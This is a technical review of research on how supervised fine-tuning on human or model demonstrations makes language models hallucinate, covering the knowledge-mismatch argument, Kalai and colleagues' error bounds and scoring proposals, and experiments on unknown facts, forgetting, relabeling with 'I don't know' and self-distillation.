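| Demonstrator knows more | 57.8% | 37.2% | 5% | 3% |
| Demonstrator knows less | 57.1% | 2.9% | 40% | 38% |

The two models give almost the same number of right answers, so a test that counted only right answers would not show the difference. One model can also have both problems. A doctor who writes demonstrations may know more than the model about rare diseases but less about television, and so teach it to guess about the diseases and withhold answers it knows about television.

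### From behavior cloning to ChatGPT

Leo Gao made this argument in 2021 about behavior cloning, which trains a system to copy recorded human actions. SFT on demonstrations is a form of behavior cloning. Gao pointed out that when the person could see something the system cannot, the system in effect guesses it, then acts as confidently as if it had seen it.

In October of that year, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a related problem, which it credits to earlier papers. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert was told. When the model has to choose, it picks each box with equal probability, which is reasonable.

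The trouble comes after the choice. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can infer that it holds the prize. If the model opens box 1 and treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it reaches the same conclusion:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

Here a is the choice of a box, and do(a) means that someone made the choice without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. A language model can make this mistake when its own earlier text is part of its input. After guessing a date, it may continue as if the date came from someone who knew it, so one guess can lead to a paragraph of consistent falsehoods.

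They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, where one machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In one run, a model that treated its own past choices as an expert's played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. Models that treated their choices as uninformed explored more and found the best machine. There were only three runs of each kind, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

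Ortega and colleagues propose having the expert say what they would have done at each point the model reaches. Recorded demonstrations can't supply this, and the researchers left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, applied the knowledge argument to chatbots in an April 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. Suppose the training data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the answer, "Solo," is already in the model's graph, the model learns to give answers from the graph, but if it is missing, the model learns to produce a title anyway. Schulman also described the reverse case, in which training causes a model to withhold information.

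He expected the same problem when a small model copies a larger one, as Alpaca did. Both labelers and larger models usually write answers without information about what the model in training has already learned.

The language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote up the argument that month, crediting Schulman. He adds that a model trained on an unfamiliar answer might just memorize it, which would do little harm. But developers want models to generalize from demonstrations, and in this case the models generalize the habit of making things up. Goldberg also notes that a model copying GPT's answers could learn to abstain from answering when it has a fact that GPT lacked.

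### How far the assumptions hold

Demonstrations can teach a model when to abstain only if the model already has some internal sign of whether its answer is likely to be right. Without one, it could only abstain at random or based on crude cues such as the topic. Schulman thought models have such a sign, at least for simple questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart in which pretrained GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The SFT model in the InstructGPT study also gave many fewer false answers when told to say "no comment" unless certain.

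Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found more evidence in four leading models, including GPT-5. They had each model answer 4,326 factual questions twice, and counted the result as an abstention if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that this cut false answers from 44% to 14% of questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Inconsistent answers were therefore a useful sign that GPT-5 was likely to be wrong. But GPT-5 was trained with much more than SFT, so the result does not show that a model trained only on demonstrations would use such a sign.

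The loss can, to some extent, reward a model for using the sign correctly. The worked example assumed that the demonstrator's gaps were unrelated to the model's, but in practice an obscure fact is likely to be unfamiliar to both. Suppose the model can tell perfectly what it knows, and it doesn't know the answer to any question the demonstrator couldn't answer. All the "I don't know" responses then fall within the 40% of questions the model doesn't know, and make up an eighth of them. The loss now favors answering every question the model knows and abstaining on an eighth of the others. The share of false responses falls only from 37% to 34%, because the demonstrator still answered the other seven-eighths. Being able to tell what it knows therefore does little to make the model more truthful unless the demonstrations show it abstaining on most of what it doesn't know.

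Developers can remove the remaining condition by adapting the demonstrations to the model. If they replaced the answer to every question the model doesn't know with "I don't know," the same loss would favor abstaining on all of them. Goldberg's conclusion that truthful answers require reinforcement learning is therefore too strong. It follows only if developers can't find out what the model knows, and they can at least estimate this by asking it questions. Goldberg is right that careless abstention data could instead teach the model a crude rule, such as declining every question about people.

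Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it scores the model's own answers, so a made-up answer can get a bad score. However, the scoring has to make abstaining worthwhile, and Schulman thought the rankings OpenAI used at the time were too coarse to do that.

### Why fitting text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without comparing what a writer and a model know. They show that a model fitted closely to text will produce errors even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the task of writing valid statements into one of recognizing them.

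Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. To use a language model as the test-taker, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then says

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements the model misclassifies, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text.

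The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model mistakes an error for a valid statement, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the error contributes at least twice as much to the model's output as to its test mistakes. The model can also make the opposite mistake and give true statements too little probability. If its totals still match those of the training text, it has to put most of the missing probability on errors.

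Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. Each person has 364 wrong dates (ignoring leap years) and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know." In the version of the theorem that includes prompts, |V|/|E| is then 2/364, or about 0.55%. If δ were zero, a model that misclassified 10% of the test would make errors at least about 19.5% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of calibration, by which they mean how well the model matches the training text at one probability threshold, not whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the text badly. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point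 out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, and decline all others.

For arbitrary facts like birthdays, they can estimate the error rate from the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model need not be wrong about those particular birthdays. The share of facts seen once is an estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how much probability belongs to facts not seen at all, and those are the ones the model has to guess. The full bound subtracts some small terms:

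err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of examples. The bound holds with 99% probability. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the 20% becomes 18%.

This setup allows the training text to answer each question with some probability and otherwise say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues use it to explain pretraining errors, but it also describes the demonstrator who answers 95% of the time. A model that reproduces that rate on questions it has no information about will guess on 95% of them. Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 version of their paper that removing errors from training text and adding abstentions would not solve most of the problem. The abstentions have to fall on questions that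 the model can't answer.

The theory grew out of a framework by Kalai and Vempala that, according to *Innovation* (2026), has no prompts and no notion of truth independent of the training text. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The later papers add prompts and let researchers define errors as falsehoods, but they still assume that the training text is free of errors. Real text contains errors, so actual error rates may be higher.

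Facts seen once also can't explain every hallucination. Where every fact appears many times, as with most national capitals, the bound doesn't predict hallucinations. Yet models have often invented references to books and articles, although publications usually appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may store such information poorly. They also report that an empirical follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

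### Grading that rewards a guess

If later training can correct a model's guesses, something else must explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, so a model could only gain by guessing. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer with some factual errors.

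This argument is separate from the one about demonstrators. Grading can influence which data, methods and checkpoints developers choose, but it can't explain what the model learns from a given set of demonstrations, because the SFT loss contains no benchmark score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala (2025) says post-training also makes matters worse by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That describes some reward schemes but not SFT, where the penalty depends on what the demonstrator wrote.

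The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, give one point for a right one and zero for an abstention, and tell the model so in the question. Here t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, though the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9.

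In the worked example, a model that answers every question gets 60.8 of 100 right, including lucky guesses, while one that answers only what it knows gets 60. The model that guesses therefore scores slightly higher on ordinary accuracy. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the model that guesses scores about −57, while the other still scores 60.

Stating the scoring rule in the question also separates what a model knows from how willing it is to guess. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini (20.6% to 16.0%), but it also answered far more of them wrongly (76.8% to 20.8%). When the question included a rule that only right answers earned credit and an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had apparently scored lower at first because it abstained.

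Models remained overconfident even when told about the penalty. The four leading models in the 2026 study generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Their developers may not have trained them for this kind of instruction. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a model that responds well to a stated penalty may still guess when nobody mentions one.

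### What experiments should find

If the knowledge-mismatch argument is right, training a model on true answers should make it less truthful when the base model doesn't know the facts in them. Researchers could test this by comparing the result with training on the same number of facts that the base model does know. The effect should appear as more guesses and fewer abstentions on new questions beyond the model's knowledge. Errors on questions the model used to answer correctly would better fit a rival explanation, that new facts interfere with old ones.

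Replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" should reduce the guessing. Using the same number of "I don't know" responses on random questions should mostly make the model answer less often, without making it much better at choosing which questions to answer. Labelers who can search the web should cause more guessing than labelers working from memory, because their answers will go further beyond what the model knows, even though they are more accurate.

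Even if this argument is right, SFT could make a model more truthful than its base model. Pretraining also teaches a model to imitate people who know facts it hasn't learned, and people seldom publish a page to say that they don't know something. Demonstrations with more abstentions than ordinary text could therefore reduce false answers overall, while still teaching the model to guess more than it should.

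The argument also does not predict more invention when the prompt contains the source text. If a labeler summarizes an article using only the article, the model sees everything the labeler used and can learn to take details from the text by copying the labeler. Ortega and colleagues reach the same result for the boxes: a model that is told where the prize is can copy the expert without delusion. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that require a model's own knowledge. The low rate of closed-domain hallucination after SFT in the InstructGPT study fits this prediction.

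The protection depends on labelers keeping to the text. If someone summarizing a news story adds a senator's party from memory, the demonstration again contains a detail whose source the model lacks, and the model may learn to add such details to other summaries. A gap in ability can have the same effect. If a labeler works out a total from a long table in the prompt and states it plainly, a model that has the table but can't do the sum can still learn to state a total with the same confidence.

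## Controlled experiments with facts the model does not know

The knowledge-mismatch argument predicts that training a model on true answers can make it less truthful if the answers contain facts it does not know. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by training models on short factual questions and varying how many of the answers are new to the model. As predicted, the models guessed on questions beyond their knowledge. They also started to get questions wrong that they used to answer correctly, which the argument does not predict. Most of the experiments measure this loss, and the best evidence indicates that it comes from interference between new facts and similar old ones.

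### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this research in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used questions with one-line answers, such as "Where is Paris located?", from the EntityQuestions dataset. They first tested which answers the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew, then trained copies of it on sets of 6,142 questions that differed in the share of unknown answers. The questions covered 12 relations, such as a person's birthplace or spouse. No person, place or thing appeared in both the training and test sets, so a trained model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

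They call their sorting method SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). It puts each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, it records one greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. These 170 answers determine the question's category:

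| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

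The categories are estimates. SLiCK counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, and in a sample of 100 answers that did not match, ten were paraphrases or differed only in how specific they were. Some questions are also ambiguous, such as those about Benedict, which is the name of several places. But the trained models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the Unknown label is right in most cases.

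In most of these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition is much narrower than the usual one, which covers any made-up statement. It excludes false answers to questions the model could never answer, which the mismatch argument is about. It also includes two different failures, because Gekhman and colleagues do not distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but no longer produces.

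### Learned slowly and at a cost

The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the models had learned most of the known training answers but few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as they learned the rest. By 50 epochs the models had memorized their whole training sets, and models trained on more Unknown facts did worse on the test.

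The effect is clearest in models trained on a single category. The table compares each model at its best epoch, where a developer using early stopping would end the training, with the same model after 50 epochs:

| Training facts | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, best epoch | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
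| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorizing 6,142 Unknown facts, the model got more than 40% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with all ten prompts. At its best epoch, it got 95.6% of them right, so early stopping prevented most of the loss of accuracy.

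A training set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could itself lower accuracy. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from their mixed sets and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference to accuracy at the best epoch. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the smaller sets were more accurate, so training on the Unknown facts for that long had lowered accuracy.

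A simple regression describes the trend across all the mixed sets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known facts the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and u is the same for Unknown facts. If half of the set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for such a set also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the fiftieth. The regression used data from the same runs, so it was not an independent prediction, but it suggests that learning an Unknown fact lowers accuracy about as much as learning a known fact raises it.

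Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results, ahead of training on HighlyKnown facts, the most familiar ones. It gave 69.9% accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions, compared with 60.1% for training on HighlyKnown facts, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown questions. All the training sets had the same format, so this result counts against a strict form of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Accuracy also fell on seven relations that the training sets left out, such as who founded an organization. The drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training sets. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge.

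*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. To control what the model knew, the researchers invented 3,000 people, taught it about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, and kept the rest unknown. Accuracy on known people's birth years was 25.2% when the training questions about birth years concerned unknown people, compared with 54.9% when all the training facts were known. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 points. With real facts from EntityQuestions, the researchers report average drops of 36.9% on the type of question with unknown answers, 3.3% on the other types in training, and 6.9% on a broader set.

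### Guessing on questions it cannot answer

These losses leave open whether unfamiliar facts also teach a model to guess when it has no answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model that can't work out the answers to some training questions can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer those questions usually have. They call the result a "blind guess":

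P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the training answer to example i, and L is the loss. P is a single distribution over answers that the model uses for every unfamiliar question. In SFT, the best P gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the unfamiliar examples.

The first experiment used multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second set, half were B and half were C. In the second set, a model that can't answer the unfamiliar questions has an average loss of ln 4 (about 1.39) if it gives all four letters the same probability, but only ln 2 (about 0.69) if it splits its probability evenly between B and C. On familiar test questions, both models favored the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions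 moved toward an even split over all four letters, while the second model's moved toward B and C.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts, then trained three models on different versions of the data:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
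- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, the model increasingly answered "I don't know."
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

This experiment strongly supports the mismatch argument. The models were trained on the same questions, and two of them on the same number of abstentions, but only the one whose abstentions matched the gaps in its own knowledge learned when to abstain. The experiment also shows that the model had some internal signal of which questions were unfamiliar. The main limitation is that Kang and colleagues trained and tested each model on one narrow kind of question.

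Reinforcement learning, which used rewards instead of training answers, produced the same pattern. The model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, it learned to guess when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0. When abstaining scores 0, a guess is worthwhile only if its probability p of being right is above 60%, because the expected score, 2p − 3(1 − p), is positive only above that point.

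Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabeling, using a training set in which half the facts were Unknown. They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those, which together imply these shares of all test questions:

| Training answers for Unknown facts | Epoch | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
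| "I don't know" | Best | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best epoch, relabeling removed about three fifths of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. It also made long training safer, because it left no new facts to memorize. Accuracy on attempted questions was 61.8% both at the best epoch and after long training. The number of right answers dropped slightly with long training because the model answered less often.

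### Why the model loses facts it knew

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of the errors on known facts. The main experiments trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Within one or two epochs, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. In a run without Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling to about 85% or 86%.

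Accuracy fell more for less secure knowledge. On MaybeKnown questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Surprisingly, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions dropped from roughly 15% to below 5% when it was trained only on HighlyKnown facts, but hardly changed when Unknown facts were included. Training only on HighlyKnown facts may therefore make a model's weakest knowledge harder to retrieve.

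Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss:

- **A habit of answering.** SFT rewards an answer to every question, so the model may learn to answer without relying on what it knows. The damage should then be similar whatever the new facts are about.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts may push out old ones as the model runs out of room. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts, again whatever they are about.
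- **Interference.** An adjustment that stores a new fact may also change the answers to questions about similar things. The damage should then depend on how closely new and old facts resemble each other.

To separate these, they taught the model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena," from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee." The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts.

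They then replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters, to create intermediate degrees of resemblance. The similarity figures compare the base model's internal representations of the invented names with those of real cities, before any fine-tuning:

| Names in 10,000 new facts | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
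| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The resemblance must be in the place's name rather than in the answer. In a further test with a million facts, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like labels and by 4 points when they had identifiers. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random codes made little difference.

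They explain the result by treating the model's factual memory as a table in which similar names have similar addresses. When training stores "Bergadena is in Greece," it also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the similarity between the two names. Adding up the effects of many new facts gives this approximation:

Pr(forget h) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h/d)) )

Here h is a known fact, and m_h is its margin, or how far the model scores the right answer above the nearest rival. S_h is the sum of the squared similarities between h's name and each new name, η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in the model's representations, and g is a decreasing function. A hundred times as many new facts with the same average squared similarity would make S_h a hundred times larger and the disturbance ten times larger. The model forgets a fact more easily when its margin is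 small, which would explain why it forgets MaybeKnown facts more often. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, because its derivation relies on idealized assumptions. One is that all the new facts have different answers, which was not true of the countries they used.

The experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity, since a million facts about identifiers also use capacity. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing. A model might learn to guess a country whenever it sees an unusual place name, but treat "Loc_fcfb46ee" as a different kind of thing. That habit would also harm answers about real places more when the invented names look real. Kaplan and colleagues say that the three explanations can be true together. They tested only facts that the model knew well, so their results do not conflict with Kang and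 colleagues' evidence of guessing on unfamiliar questions.

Other experiments also point to surface resemblance. Dang and colleagues trained a model on questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, then tested it on reworded questions about known people. Across 12 such tasks, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (whether the year is even), and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned these models on new people, the facts already stored about others quickly degraded. Even before fine-tuning, the models were overconfident about people they had never seen, starting when they began to learn facts about individuals, so demonstrations are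 not the only source of such guesses.

### Learning the task without losing the facts

If new facts cause the damage, one remedy is to stop the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only the model's attention layers, which bring together information from different tokens. They did not train the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and are thought to store many of the model's facts. Accuracy on held-out known facts stayed at 93.1%, against 78.0% for standard SFT, because the model learned almost none of the Unknown facts. It still got 94.6% of the known training questions right, so it had learned the task.

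Their other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, save a copy as a "teacher," and continue training the original on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher, student)

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much that matters. The table compares this with other methods, each at its best setting:

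| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Stronger weight decay (keeps parameters small) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving parameters from a saved copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| The same penalty, weighted by importance to known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
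| LoRA (trains a small set of added parameters) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation kept accuracy within about 2 points of the 93% peak while the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard SFT. Methods that limit changes to the parameters were much less effective at preserving accuracy. In the experiment with invented places, restricting the KL term to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as using the full term, but restricting it to 76 random tokens had no benefit. Self-distillation apparently protects old facts by keeping the probabilities of plausible answers stable.

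Attention-only training may not work as well on larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B still caused forgetting, so they had to train only one of the four sets of parameters in the attention layers. Self-distillation worked on both models.

The order of the training data also matters. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on a small set of known facts. When known facts made up 20% of the training set, this order worked nearly as well as training on known facts alone, and much better than mixing the same examples at random. It also helped with types of question that the final known facts did not cover, so the gain does not come only from rehearsing the same kind of fact.

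None of these methods trains the model to abstain. If every training question has an answer, a model that keeps all its old facts may still guess on questions it can't answer. Relabeling unfamiliar facts addresses this guessing and self-distillation addresses forgetting, but nobody has tested whether a model needs both.

### From one-line facts to ordinary requests

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and responses. A language model extracted the facts from these examples and turned them into short questions. The researchers held out some of the questions and measured accuracy on the 229 of those that the base model knew well. They measured helpfulness by the model's win rate against reference responses to 200 AlpacaEval instructions.

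| Model | AlpacaEval | Factual accuracy after five epochs | Change from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

With standard SFT, the model became more helpful but lost facts. Its accuracy peaked at 86.9% after three epochs, the highest of any run, then fell by 7.4 points. It ended only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six questions. Training seems to have first made the model better at producing what it knew, then undone that gain. The AlpacaEval scores are also imprecise, since the base model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% in repeated tests.

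The timing of the loss is more worrying than its size. By AlpacaEval, the best point to stop standard SFT was after the fourth epoch, but factual accuracy had already dropped from 86.9% to 80.3% by then. A developer who chose a checkpoint by judges' preferences would have missed the loss. The same could happen in a project like InstructGPT, where human judges favored late checkpoints. Early stopping preserves factual accuracy only if developers measure it, and the safe number of epochs will differ between training setups. Accuracy peaked within two epochs in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment but only after five to ten in Gekhman and colleagues'.

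OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's responses, so the trial provides little evidence about how human demonstrations affect a model. People may draw on different facts, make different mistakes and abstain more or less often than the model does. The OpenAssistant data provides more direct evidence because volunteers wrote it. Becker and colleagues also found fewer false claims in long answers there when the training responses contained only facts the model knew.

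The effects may be weaker in ordinary instruction tuning because many requests are for writing or editing and need few facts. Gekhman and colleagues did not test mixtures that include such tasks. But the effects may also be stronger, because labelers write about real people and places whose names closely resemble those the model already knows, and that resemblance made new facts harmful in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

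Even a few facts unknown to the model may reduce accuracy if the training data contain nothing else on the subject. Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of the facts about one attribute with unknown ones. Accuracy declined only gradually when the remaining known facts stayed in the training set, but much faster when the researchers removed them. By analogy, a handful of demonstrations about rare diseases could do more harm if all the facts in them are unknown to the model than if some are known. No one has tested this with demonstrations written by experts.

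Relabeling is also harder for long answers than for short ones. If a one-line answer is unfamiliar to the model, "I don't know" can replace all of it. But a labeler's biography of a minor politician may contain ten facts, four of them unfamiliar to the model, and replacing the whole biography with "I don't know" would teach the model to leave out the other six as well. A better response would omit only the unfamiliar facts, but Kang and colleagues point out that such responses can be expensive to collect.

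## Experiments that rewrite demonstrations to fit what the model knows

Several research teams have kept the prompts in an instruction dataset but changed the responses to include only facts the base model can recall. Long answers from models trained on the changed data usually contain fewer false claims, but they often contain less information too.

Nobody can inspect a model's knowledge directly, so each method measures it indirectly. Some researchers check whether the model answers a question correctly. Others check whether it generates a claim itself, or how much probability it assigns to a human-written claim.

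### Marking unfamiliar answers

In *R-Tuning*, an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the base model each training question once. They added "I am sure" to the training answer if the model's answer matched the reference, and "I am unsure" if it did not. The main version keeps the true answer either way, so the model still trains on unfamiliar facts but also learns to mark them as uncertain. A variant replaces the unfamiliar answer with an expression of uncertainty, much like the relabeling in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

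Larger models gained more from R-Tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from subjects in the training set, LLaMA 13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary SFT, but a 3-billion-parameter model scored about 25 with either. After R-Tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model also declined at least 96% of questions that have no answer, such as ones about invented concepts. After ordinary SFT, it declined at most 12%, even though the prompt allowed it to. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that declined every question would score 100%.

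*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports that models trained in this way decline many questions they could answer. One cause it identifies is that the training data may keep the answer to one question but use "I don't know" for another that the model represents similarly. The model then tends to decline both.

### Training on the model's own answers

A biography contains many facts, so a single label for the whole response does not suit it. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) avoided judging individual facts by having the base model write the responses to prompts that need facts. They first sorted the prompts by whether a good response needs facts, and kept the human responses to those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For a prompt that needs facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, the base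 model wrote ten responses after seeing five similar prompts with human responses. SFT then used both the human and the model-written responses.

The idea came from a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B. On a test of 183 biographies, 39.1% of the base model's claims were correct, or 55.4% with retrieved documents. Lin and colleagues trained one copy of the model on biographies written with retrieval and another on biographies written without it. The first copy was slightly less accurate than the second (35.7% against 37.9%), though its training text was more accurate. That difference could be chance. Accuracy fell much further, to 23.5%, when preference training taught the model to prefer the biographies written with retrieval to its own.

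The main experiment used Llama 2 70B, trained on 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Training on the model's own answers to factual prompts raised accuracy on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average biography had 7.3 fewer errors and only 1.2 fewer correct claims. A judge model preferred the new model's responses to those of the ordinary SFT model in 51.2% of comparisons, so the two were about equally helpful. But accuracy did not improve on a more varied set of 141 factual prompts (54.2% against 54.4%).

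Becker and colleagues repeated the method with a much smaller model, Qwen 3 4B, and found no benefit. In biographies, 34.0% of claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT.

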